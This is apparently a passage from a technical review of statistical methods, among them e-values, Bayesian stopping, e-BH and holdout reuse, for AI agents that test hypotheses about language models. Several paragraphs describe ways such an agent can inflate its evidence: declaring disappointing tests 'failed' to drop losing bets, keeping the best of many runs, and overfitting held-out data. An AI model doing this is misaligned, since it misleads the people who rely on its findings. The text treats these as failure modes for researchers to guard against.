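| Two looks: 10 hits out of 12, otherwise 17 out of 24 | 4.3% | 92% | 17.3 |
| Bet on 75%, stopping at 20 units or 24 pairs | 2.8% | 85% | 15.5 |
| Bet on 75%, stopping at 20 units or 30 pairs | 3.1% | 91% | 16.3 |

With a limit of 24 pairs, betting misses more good explanations than a single test does. Raising the limit to 30 recovers the lost power and still uses about a third fewer pairs on average. When the explanation is worthless, nearly every run reaches the limit, so betting no longer reduces the number of pairs used.

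The two-look plan does very well, and an agent that is certain to look only twice should probably use it. But if the agent has 16 hits after 24 pairs and decides to try a few more, the plan's guarantee no longer holds. The betting agent can raise its limit at any time without losing its guarantee.

The loss of power is greater for small effects. De la Peña and colleagues calculated the power for a null hypothesis of 50%, a true rate of 60%, and at most 150 observations. Stopping when the e-value reaches 20 gives a power of 64%. If the investigator commits to ending at 150 observations, the threshold can drop to about 13.2, which raises the power to 71% and keeps the false positive rate just under 5%. This lower threshold is unsafe for anyone who might continue past 150. A single test after all 150 observations would have a power of about 77%.

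### Savings in practice

Researchers have measured the savings mainly on benchmarks, where the aim is to score a model or compare two. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied a group-sequential plan with Pocock thresholds to existing results for 206 models that answer questions about images. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took 20% of the benchmark.

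Across 1,000 pairs of leading models, the savings depended on how far apart the models were. If the gap was more than 2 points, the plan usually saved at least 60% of the examples. If it was less than 1.2 points, the comparison typically used the whole benchmark. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation. They add that testing in stages can take longer even when it uses less computing, because each batch has to wait for the previous one.

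Arviv and colleagues also report that their plan separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. This comparison favours the sequential plan, which could use up to 14,400 examples. They acknowledge that a fixed-size test is more powerful for the same number of examples. They also did not correct for comparing so many pairs.

There is less evidence about e-processes specifically, although *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents them as a way to choose a trained model's settings with fewer labelled examples. For an investigating agent, the benchmark results suggest that sequential testing will greatly reduce the amount of testing needed for obvious mechanisms but make little difference for subtle ones.

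### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesian statisticians think this effort addresses the wrong problem. Suppose two agents each have 13 hits and 3 misses on the same prompts, but one had planned to test 16 pairs and the other stopped because it was ahead. They have identical data about the same feature, so it seems strange that one should have weaker evidence because of what it would have done if the results had been different.

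Bayesians make this precise with the stopping rule principle, by which the reason for stopping has no bearing on what the data show. In Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_0 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)}$$

where $H_0$ is the null hypothesis, $H_1$ the alternative and $D$ the data. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, from before the experiment, and the second is the Bayes factor. As *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains, stopping when ahead makes some results more likely to turn up, but it does so equally under both hypotheses. The effect cancels out of the Bayes factor.

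In the worked example, the Bayes factor equals the agent's wealth, 24.3. If the explanation had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, it now has a 96% chance. If only one in 20 of the agent's explanations is right, the chance is now 56%. The e-value alone can't give these probabilities, because they also depend on how plausible the explanation was at the start.

In this example, the two sides calculate the same number but use it differently. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, note that this holds whenever the null hypothesis is a single distribution, such as a fair coin. A Bayes factor against it then behaves like a bettor's wealth, and rejecting the null when the factor reaches 20 keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%. The two sides disagree about more complicated null hypotheses and about priors that people choose for convenience.

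### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, applies the Bayesian view to the evaluation of language models. The paper, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a tool called optstop. After each batch of results, optstop computes a 97% credible interval, which is a range that contains the true score with 97% probability according to the model and its prior. It stops when

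$$W = \theta_U - \theta_L < \delta$$

where $\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$ are the ends of the interval and $\delta$ is a width that the user chooses, for example 5 percentage points. If the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, optstop can stop for that reason instead.

Pilditch tested Optstop on nine evaluations, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and the score at the stopping point differed from the full score by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The biggest saving came from stopping after 54 of 2,000 attempts, which could cover at most 54 of the 200 questions. This is fine for estimating an average score, but not for finding a single question that exposes a problem.

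A precision rule also has a different purpose from a bet. If the French explanation is right 75% of the time, the agent needs about 23 pairs to show that the explanation beats chance, but around 1,400 to get a 97% interval for its accuracy that is narrower than 5 points.

Rare events are a particular danger because a long run of clean replies produces a narrow interval near zero. In a simple model with a flat prior, the interval becomes narrower than 5 percentage points after 68 clean replies. A target model that misbehaved in 1% of replies would produce 68 clean replies in a row about half the time. Optstop therefore multiplies the width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. In the same simple model, this raises the wait to 348 clean replies and reduces the chance of missing the behaviour to about 3%.

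Optstop controls the width of its intervals, but not how often they contain the true value. In one set of simulations, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to the limited amount of data. Pilditch also says that the stopping rule principle does not strictly apply to optstop's calculations for individual questions, because their prior changes with the data. It does apply to the overall scores, which use a fixed prior. Optstop also assumes that questions come in random order, and an agent that chooses each prompt in response to the last one breaks this assumption.

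### Which priors survive optional stopping

The best-known defence of optional stopping for Bayesians is a set of simulations by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder in 2014. Half of his simulated experiments had no effect, and the other half had an effect drawn at random from the prior. Each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until it had 25 observations. Rouder found that the final odds were calibrated, which means that among experiments that ended at 10 to 1 in favour of an effect, for example, about ten had a real effect for every one that didn't.

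de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, agree with the mathematics but question what it means in practice. Rouder's result is an average over effects drawn from the prior. In a real investigation the effect has one fixed size, and most researchers use a standard prior that they don't literally believe. One popular choice for comparing averages, the Cauchy prior, gives a probability of more than one in 20 to an effect larger than six standard deviations in one direction.

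They therefore repeated the simulation with a fixed effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With a fixed sample size, the reported odds were only slightly off. When the simulation could stop early, the odds at the stopping point were significantly too high on average. This stricter kind of calibration held only for certain priors on background quantities that both hypotheses share, such as the amount of noise in the measurements, and not for the size of the effect, which is what an agent usually wants to know.

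Some priors cause a deeper problem because they depend on the design of the experiment. An example is Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for coin tosses and therefore for hits and misses. For a fixed number of tosses it is

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the probability of heads. The general recipe gives a different prior if the experimenter stops after, say, three heads in a row. An agent that doesn't know when it will stop can't know which version to use, so it isn't even clear what calibration would mean.

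Few people believe this prior. It makes a coin whose chance of heads is within one percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times as likely as one within a point of 50%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use the prior whether they would accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the coin is that extreme and loses a dollar if it is that close to fair. The prior makes this bet favourable, but most of them refused it.

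*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) concludes that whether a Bayesian method can handle optional stopping depends on the models, the priors and the purpose of the analysis. This matters for audits that compare two rates, such as how often a target misbehaves with and without a suspected trigger phrase. The null hypothesis is that the two rates are equal, but their shared value is unknown, so the null includes many distributions. In the paper's 2017 version, de Heide and Grünwald report that the default Bayes factors for such comparisons fail every test of optional stopping that they consider, including control of the false positive rate. An agent that watches for a trigger effect as the data arrive should use an e-process built for two unknown rates.

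With an e-process, at most 5% of worthless explanations will ever pass, whatever the explanations are and whatever makes the agent stop. A Bayesian posterior gives the probability that a particular finding is true, which an e-process does not. The posterior remains correct on average after optional stopping if the prior matches the range of cases the agent meets. An agent with a record of how its past explanations turned out may be able to build such a prior. Without one, it can at least simulate its own stopping rule with several fixed hit rates and see how far off the reported odds are.

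The difference matters most when an agent stops because it likes the result. Suppose it puts a flat prior on the hit rate and stops as soon as its 95% credible interval excludes 50%. Even if the explanation is worthless, the interval will eventually exclude 50%, just as repeated p-values eventually reach significance. A Bayesian could reply that a flat prior gives zero probability to a hit rate of exactly 50%, and that an agent that takes the possibility of a worthless explanation seriously should give 50% a probability of its own. The calculation then becomes a Bayes factor against a single null hypothesis, and the agent can stop when it reaches 20 with the same protection as the bettor.

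## What happens when the agent changes its hypothesis midway

The betting agent tested one explanation from start to finish, but real agents keep revising theirs. InterpAgent revised its label for the French feature four times, and each version described informal French about technology problems. Anytime-valid methods, whose error guarantee holds whenever the agent stops, allow it to change its next experiment or its next bet at any time. But if it changes the claim, the evidence for the new claim must start again at 1, and only data collected after the change can count.

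### Which changes keep the evidence

After any pair of prompts, the agent can write harder controls, try a different style of French, or raise its guess of the hit rate from 75% to 90%. It is still betting against the same null hypothesis, that "informal French" picks the right prompt at most half the time.

Rewording a hypothesis is harmless if the new wording makes the same prediction about every pair that the agent might test. Otherwise the agent has a new claim. The agent can check this by comparing the old and new wording on each part of a testable claim: component, behaviour, population, size and comparison. Adding "about technology problems" changes which prompts should activate the feature, so it requires a restart.

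Suppose the agent has 9 hits in 12 pairs for "informal French", which gives it a wealth of 4.8. It now suspects that the topic matters too, so it compares informal French about technology with informal French about other things. Suppose the topic makes no difference, so the new explanation is right half the time.

- **Restarting at 1:** the agent needs eight straight hits, or a longer run with some misses, to reach 20. The probability that it ever does is at most 5%.
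- **Carrying over the 4.8:** four straight hits are enough. The limit on the false positive rate rises to 4.8/20, or 24%, and the agent passes within 20 pairs about 17% of the time.

The 4.8 was real evidence that the feature responds to French, but it had no bearing on the topic.

Rescoring the old pairs is also unsafe. Suppose the agent looks through the 12 results for a description that fits them, and considers 100 unrelated descriptions that are all worthless. The probability that at least one fits 11 or more of the pairs is

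$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{13}{4096}\right)^{100} \approx 27\%$$

A score of 11 out of 12 would give a wealth of 43, so the agent could report a finding without running any new prompts. This can happen even if the agent never lists 100 descriptions, because a language model that reads the results and writes a description to fit them is doing much the same search.

The agent can still use the old pairs to choose its new explanation and to decide how much to bet on it. If the new explanation is right 75% of the time, confirming it takes about 23 new pairs.

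*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a brain-imaging research platform that requires each follow-up analysis to begin as a new episode, with its target, method, data and stopping rule fixed in advance. In one project, an open screen of six categories suggested several contrasts. A researcher chose to compare speech with tools, and the platform froze the evaluation rule before anyone analysed new stimuli. The agent system in *Principia* (2026) instead replaces a hypothesis with its revised version and keeps the original evidence attached. That is a reasonable way to organise an agent's memory, but the old evidence can't count as a test of the revised hypothesis.

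A log helps readers see when a claim changed. The protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) ties each change in an agent's belief to a particular piece of evidence. In the paper, every hypothesis to which the agent initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended up as "supported". The agent may have judged well at the start, or it may have been biased toward keeping the hypotheses it initially favored.

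### What each restart costs

Each restart has its own 5% risk, so an agent that tests five versions of an explanation can have an overall risk of up to 25%.

One solution is to double the required wealth with each new explanation, so that the agent needs 40 for the first, 80 for the second, 160 for the third, and so on. The risks are then 1/40, 1/80, 1/160 and so on, which never add up to more than 1/20, however many times the agent revises its explanation. If an explanation is right 75% of the time, each doubling takes about five more pairs.

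An agent can also write down the rival explanations at the start, as the agent that studied head 9.9 did with its five hypotheses. It can then bet on all of them at once and shift its attention to the leading one without restarting, because it didn't fit any of them to the results. It still has to correct for testing multiple claims.

Nobody has yet found a general way for an agent to keep using its old data after it modifies a hypothesis. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent method from Google DeepMind for agents that search a model for patterns of behaviour. It lists both hypothesis modification and data reuse as open questions.

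### A null hypothesis that covers the revisions

An agent can change its hypothesis without restarting if its null hypothesis rules out every version it might try. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use this idea to look for groups of inputs on which a model performs badly. Their null hypothesis is that the model meets a minimum score on every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases. Under that null, a bet against any group has no positive expected profit, so the auditor can switch from one group to another and carry over its wealth from earlier bets.

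One test examined a language model that extracted social information, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the required minimum was 83%. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to sample mostly from those with low accuracy.

Rejecting a broad null shows only that some failure exists. If the auditor wants to report that the model fails on housing, it needs a separate test of that claim, with the betting score starting at 1. Similarly, an agent could bet against the null that none of its explanations of a feature beats chance. A score that reached 20 would show that at least one of them did, though not necessarily the last one it tried.

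An agent that changes its hypothesis also keeps the losses from its first one. If its first explanation gets 6 hits in 12 pairs, it has 0.18 units left, and a good second explanation would take about 36 more pairs to reach 20 units. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the initial stake between games that start at different times. An agent that holds back half its unit until the thirteenth pair would need about 28 more pairs instead of 36. If its first explanation was good, splitting the stake would add about five pairs.

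### POPPER: many tests of one claim

The best-known system that combines agents with e-values changes its experiments and keeps its claim fixed. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, call it POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. It takes a general statement, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling protein in the immune system), and tests it in rounds:

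1. A design agent proposes a narrower claim that can be tested with the available data, along with its null hypothesis. It criticises and improves its own proposal.
2. A relevance checker, which is another language model, scores how strongly the main null hypothesis implies the narrower one. If the score is too low, the design agent has to propose something else.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
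4. POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the evidence so far. It stops when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$, or when it runs out of rounds.

The conversion uses a formula called a p-to-e calibrator:

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of $e$ is $\int_0^1 \kappa p^{\kappa-1}\,dp = 1$, as an e-value requires. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the formula becomes $e = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.05 then gives an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of 0.000625 to give an e-value of 20.

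Converting a p-value works with any valid test, but it wastes evidence when a direct bet is possible. The 9 hits in 12 pairs have a p-value of 0.073, which converts to an e-value of 1.9, whereas the direct bet gave 4.8. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, mention an alternative calibrator, $e = 1/\sqrt{p} - 1$, which gives larger e-values for small p-values. But it turns a p-value of 1 into 0, and multiplying by 0 would permanently erase the evidence.

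Huang and colleagues print an example for ZAP70. This is how it works out with $\kappa = 0.5$:

| Round | What POPPER tested | p-value | e-value | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the ZAP70 protein physically interacts with parts of the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Whether ZAP70's activity is correlated with that of pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
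| 3 | Whether genetic variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway | None | None | 2.67 |
| 4 | Whether rare variants of ZAP70 are associated with related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

The third test produced no p-value. The published algorithm leaves failed tests out of the product, which would give a total of 61.5. The published total is 30.78, almost exactly half of that, so the program seems to have multiplied by 0.5 for the failed test, as if its p-value had been 1. Both totals exceed the threshold of 10 that Huang and colleagues used for a 10% false positive rate.

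Counting a failed round against the agent is safer than leaving it out. Leaving it out is valid only if the failure had nothing to do with the result. If the execution agent can see a disappointing result and then declare that the test failed, it can remove losing bets from the record.

### What POPPER's guarantee depends on

Huang and colleagues prove that POPPER's false positive rate is at most $\alpha$ under three assumptions:

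- **Implication:** if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every narrower test is true as well.
- **Sequential information:** each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, given all the data from earlier rounds.
- **Optional stopping:** the decision to stop depends only on data collected so far.

To satisfy the second assumption, POPPER keeps the design agent from seeing the raw data. The agent can see the table and column names and the p-values of earlier tests, but it can't search a table for a pattern and then propose to test it. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) applies a similar restriction to code that an AI scientist writes, by making the validation file physically inaccessible while the code optimises a model.

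Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on published findings from six fields (DiscoveryBench) and on hypotheses about which genes regulate two immune proteins. They made false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data. With $\alpha$ at 10%, these were the false positive rates:

| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
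| Fisher's combined test in place of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent and doesn't allow for optional stopping. POPPER's error rate stayed close to 10%, and it detected between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Nine computational biologists had similar error rates and power on the interleukin-2 task, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster.

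The second row shows how much depends on the implication assumption, which no statistical method can check. In the main experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked relevance and approved 85% of a sample of proposed tests, while human raters approved 77%. Among 128 failed runs, 17.2% involved a test that didn't bear on the main claim in the required way. When the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku ran the whole system with the same formula and threshold, the false positive rate on the interleukin-2 task was 78%.

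A test is valid only if a positive result would be impossible, apart from chance, when the main claim is false. Showing that the main claim predicts the result isn't enough, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, if a "value fetcher" head in LLaMA-7B helps the model to answer, it should attend to the right object. But a head can attend to the right object without helping, so repeating the attention test would seem to strengthen the evidence for the main claim without testing it.

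POPPER's self-criticism step encourages this mistake by having the agent check whether the main hypothesis implies the narrower one. The relevance checker then applies the correct test, which is whether the main *null* implies the narrower null.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, point to a published POPPER error of this kind. An agent may conclude that a gene regulates the immune response because the gene has a significant association with genetic variants in one type of immune cell. They also show that p-values depend on the analyst. Using the same survey, they told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression and another to find none. Both agents made defensible choices, and they reported p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. With $\kappa = 0.5$, those convert to e-values of 20.4 and 0.54, so one motivated analysis could pass a threshold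 of 20.

Fa and Culjak's main criticism is that POPPER has only analysed existing databases, where no new experiment can settle a dispute. An agent that studies a language model, however, can usually get fresh data by running new prompts.

POPPER's models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably judge implications better. The experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku show why anyone who reuses the design should measure its false positive rate again with their own model. Madras and colleagues avoid the problem by not using narrower tests. They require each hypothesis to state in detail how to test it, and they filter out those that don't.

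### Combining evidence from several agents

POPPER can multiply its e-values because it runs its tests in sequence, and each test is valid given the earlier results. Multiplying e-values fails when agents share data. If ten agents analyse the same prompts and each gets an e-value of 2, the product is 1,024, but together they have no more evidence than one of them.

Averaging is always valid, whatever the agents share. If each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so does their average. Suppose that ten agents test the same explanation, and one finishes at 60 while the other nine finish at 0.5:

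| Method | Combined evidence | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.45 | Always |
| Product | 0.12 | Only if each e-value is fair given the others before it, as with separate fresh prompts |
| Maximum | 60 | No |

Reporting the maximum would mean keeping the best run, and with ten agents, the probability that at least one reaches 20 on a worthless explanation can be as high as 50%. The average is 6.45, which is too low to report. The leading agent would need about 196 to bring the average to 20 with the other nine still at 0.5.

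Vovk and Wang prove in *E-values* (2019) that averaging the agents' e-values is essentially the best method that treats all agents alike and works for any kind of dependence. If one agent has better tools, the team can give its e-value more weight, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes, but the team has to choose the weights before seeing the results.

The choice between averaging and multiplying therefore affects how a team should divide its work. Ten agents with separate prompts can pool their evidence and reach a conclusion much sooner. If they all reuse the same prompts, the extra agents mainly check each other's analysis.

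### Reporting many claims at once

An agent that labels many features needs to limit how many of its reports are false, and a 5% false positive rate per claim doesn't do this. Suppose it tests explanations of 100 features, only five explanations are right, and its tests have 80% power. It will report about four true findings and nearly five false ones (5% of 95).

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among all the claims that the agent reports. (If it reports nothing, the share counts as zero.) Wang and Ramdas developed a way to control it with e-values, called e-BH after the Benjamini–Hochberg method for p-values. The agent ranks the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which

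$$\frac{k\, e_{[k]}}{K} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where $e_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value. It then reports the top $k$ claims. For 100 features and a 10% false discovery rate, the bar depends on how many claims pass together:

| Number of claims reported | e-value that each claim needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 5 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 20 |

Suppose the five largest e-values are 1,500, 700, 400, 180 and 150, and the rest are below 10. The agent can report the first three, because 400 is above the 333 required for three claims. It can't report the fourth, because 180 is below the 250 required for four. If ten features instead had e-values of 120 each, the agent could report all ten, although none would pass alone.

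The proof is short. If the agent reports $R$ claims, each of them has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$. A false claim $j$ adds $1/R$ to the false share, and this is at most $\alpha E_j/K$. Adding up over the worthless hypotheses gives

$$\text{false share} \le \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{j\ \text{worthless}} E_j$$

There are at most $K$ worthless hypotheses, and each $E_j$ has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds even when the e-values are dependent, which is useful inside a language model because many features respond to the same text. By contrast, *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes that dependence can inflate the false discovery rate of the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg method by a factor of up to about $\log K$, or 4.6 for 100 features.

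A higher threshold reduces power. For an explanation that is right 75% of the time, reaching an e-value of 1,000 takes about 53 pairs, compared with 23 to reach 20. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH's false discovery rate is often far below its target, which means that it misses more real findings than it needs to.

Each revised version of an explanation counts as a separate hypothesis. If the agent might try five versions of each of 100 explanations, it has 500 hypotheses, and if it reports only one claim, that claim needs an e-value of 5,000. In the standard method, the agent has to fix the number of hypotheses in advance, including any it may never test.

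Madras and colleagues tested e-BH on agents that look for patterns such as "the model writes longer recipes for this dish in French than in English". They checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Without statistical tests, the agents had average false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%, depending on the method. The researchers then had the agents use half their queries to find hypotheses and half to test them with e-BH. This brought the average down to around the 10% target, but also reduced true discoveries by 36%.

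The correction worked less well on one task, which asked when an image model draws too many right-handed people. Four of the five methods still had false discovery rates between 17% and 29%. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses were too badly formed to test properly, and e-BH can't fix that.

The DISCO method doesn't need to know the number of hypotheses in advance. It stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence for it reaches 50, after three rounds, or when the evidence falls below 0.99. In its stricter version, the agent that chooses what to test next sees only a rough band for each hypothesis's evidence, and never the target's replies. These restrictions let DISCO apply e-BH using the number of hypotheses it actually tested, with a small correction.

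DISCO made about seven true discoveries per run on both text and image tasks, compared with about three for the best of the other agents with e-BH. Its measured false discovery rate was around 1%. Reporting every hypothesis that passed its own threshold, without correcting for the number of hypotheses, did about as well on these tasks, but this uncorrected approach failed in simulations where real patterns were rare. The correction is therefore more useful when most of an agent's hypotheses are expected to be wrong.

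### When none of the hypotheses is right

All of these methods can go wrong if the correct explanation isn't on the agent's list. "Technology problems" might beat chance as an explanation of the French feature only because many of the French texts were about technology. Evidence for it would grow, and if the other explanations were worse, it would rank first.

*When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) describes a system called CARTOGRAPH that can reject every candidate model. It selects the experiment that best separates the remaining models, declares the question resolved when the experiments can tell them apart, and names no model if even the best one fits poorly. To judge the fit, it divides the best model's error by the size of the main features of the data. If this ratio is above a threshold, CARTOGRAPH withdraws any model it had named.

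The researchers gave CARTOGRAPH three models of how the body processes a drug, then simulated data from three mechanisms that none of the models could represent. Each time, CARTOGRAPH named a model within the first two rounds. As more data came in, the error ratios rose to 0.34, 0.26 and 0.33, above the threshold of 0.25, and it withdrew all three answers. In a control case where a listed model was nearly right, the ratio ended at 0.13 and CARTOGRAPH kept its answer. An agent that stopped after its first confident answer would have been wrong in three of the four cases.

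Shah and Kartik also tried a more common warning sign, the best model's uncertainty about its own predictions. This sign never triggered, because a model can make confident predictions and still be wrong.

The threshold has to be chosen with care. At 0.30, CARTOGRAPH accepted a wrong model in one of the three cases, and at 0.35 it accepted one in all three. The published figures also seem inconsistent with the rule for naming a model, which requires a lead of 2.0 over the runner-up. The control case counts as identified with a listed lead of 1.3, though the two numbers may be on different scales.

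In a test on real results, Shah and Kartik applied the refusal rule to 40 claims by A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that had reported making new materials. Experts later judged four of the claims inconclusive, and CARTOGRAPH flagged all four, along with four of the 36 confirmed claims. This is promising but weak evidence, because a method that catches only half of inconclusive claims would still catch all four one time in 16, and the researchers had used the confirmed claims to set the threshold.

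CARTOGRAPH has no guarantee against false alarms from repeated checking, but an investigating agent could add one with e-values. Suppose the agent has five explanations of a feature and wants one that covers at least 80% of the texts that activate the feature. It draws these texts at random and bets against each explanation as if the true coverage were 60%. A covered text multiplies that bet's wealth by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and an uncovered one by 0.4/0.2 = 2. If an explanation covers 80%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair.

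The agent can reject the whole list when the smallest wealth among the five games reaches 20. If the best explanation covers 18 of 30 texts, that wealth is $0.75^{18} \times 2^{12} \approx 23$, and the agent can report that none of its explanations is good enough. It doesn't need to correct for having five explanations, because if one of them were adequate, the wealth in that game alone would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The agent can then use the 12 uncovered texts to write a sixth explanation, but it has to test that explanation on new texts, with the wealth starting again at 1.

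## Confirming on unseen data and replaying the agent

An agent that uses e-values has to record every bet and restart its evidence whenever it changes its claim. It can avoid most of this bookkeeping by exploring freely, settling on one claim, and testing it once on unseen data. If nobody can collect new data, the people running the agent can rerun it many times, measure how strongly it favours analyses that happen to look significant, and correct its p-value.

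### One test on unseen data

Sample splitting means dividing the data before the investigation begins. The agent can explore one part freely, including testing after every prompt and trying a hundred descriptions. It then writes down one claim and tests it once on the held-out data. Because the agent chose the claim without seeing that data, an ordinary p-value is valid.

For the French feature, the agent could explore without limit, then draw 24 new pairs and report a finding if its final explanation got at least 17 right. An explanation no better than guessing would pass 3.2% of the time, regardless of how many others the agent had tried first.

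Splitting the data weakens the test when the agent can't collect more. If the agent had only 24 pairs and used 12 to explore, it would have to test on the other 12. Its chance of confirming an explanation that is right 80% of the time would then be 56%, down from 91% if it tested on all 24.

Someone also has to keep the two parts separate. In the first study of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents worked on Quran recitation data, and a better score could have come from either a better algorithm or a memorised answer key. The failure reports printed the expected answers. For the second study, the researchers split the data by recording, giving the agents 151 cases and holding out 107. They removed the answers from the failure reports and scored each final program themselves. An investigating agent's prompts need to be split with similar care, because near-identical sentences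 in both parts would make the test too easy.

### Why held-out data wears out

Held-out data loses its value once its results influence what the agent tries next. Suppose an agent has 100 held-out pairs and 100 worthless rules for predicting which prompt in each pair will activate a feature. It asks whether each rule scores above or below 50% on the held-out pairs, reverses the rules that score below, and combines all 100 by majority vote. With $k$ rules and $n$ pairs, the combined rule's expected score on those same pairs is about

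$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that is 79%, although the rule would score 50% on new pairs. An agent doesn't have to plan this. It can get a similar result by keeping every change that improves its held-out score.

*AIRA_2* (2026) describes the problem in agents that compete on machine learning tasks. These agents use the same validation data to guide their search and to choose their final submission. In earlier experiments, choosing the final submission by test score instead raised the share of submissions that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of this gain would occur without any overfitting, because those experiments chose and graded submissions on the same test data.

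The damage depends on how much the agent learns from the held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if everything the agent has learned fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ claims it could go on to test. If each has a probability $\beta$ of misleading it, the total risk is at most $2^k\beta$. The agent with 100 rules learned 100 bits, so the bound gives it no protection. But if an agent hears only "fail" until an explanation passes, and then stops, none of its explanations can depend on the details of the held-out data. Five attempts at the 24-pair test then carry a risk of at most 5 × 3.2%, or 16%. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the idea of compression to research agents that query one validation set repeatedly.

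Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable holdout, called Thresholdout. The agent can see all of the training data but can reach the held-out data only through a program:

1. The agent submits a quantity that it wants to check, such as the accuracy of a rule.
2. The program compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data.
3. If the two are close, allowing for some random noise, the program returns the training average. The agent learns only that the two agree.
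4. If they differ, the program returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting, but the constants in the proof are large. For 100 questions, of which at most ten reveal overfitting, the theorem requires about 14 million held-out examples to answer within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Collecting a new sample for each question would take about 415 examples per question, or 41,500 in total. By these figures, which are probably pessimistic, the reusable holdout needs fewer examples than new samples only beyond about 30,000 questions.

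### When fresh data is hard to get

An investigating agent seldom needs a reusable holdout, because it can usually send the target model more prompts, which take seconds to process.

Confirming a rare behaviour on unseen data can take many replies. If a target misbehaves in one reply out of 1,000, the agent needs about 3,000 new replies for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. Confirmation can also be slow when a person has to label the replies. If each label takes five minutes, labelling 100 new replies takes more than eight hours.

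Prompts can also be new to the investigation but familiar to the agent. If they come from a public benchmark, the agent's language model may have learned both the prompts and the published conclusions in training. Newly generated prompts are safer, because disguising public ones may not be enough. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave data from a famous minimum-wage study to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which named the study's authors in 18.7% of sessions. It still named them in 10.6% after the researchers had changed the variable names, years and proper nouns.

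### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration means publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data. It offers little protection when the data come from a language model that anyone can query, because a researcher can privately run many versions of an analysis and then preregister the one that worked.

Thomas and colleagues propose committing in advance to test a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, then publishes the prompts, settings, statistical test and rules for which future models qualify. Only the analysis of the first qualifying model released afterwards counts as confirmation.

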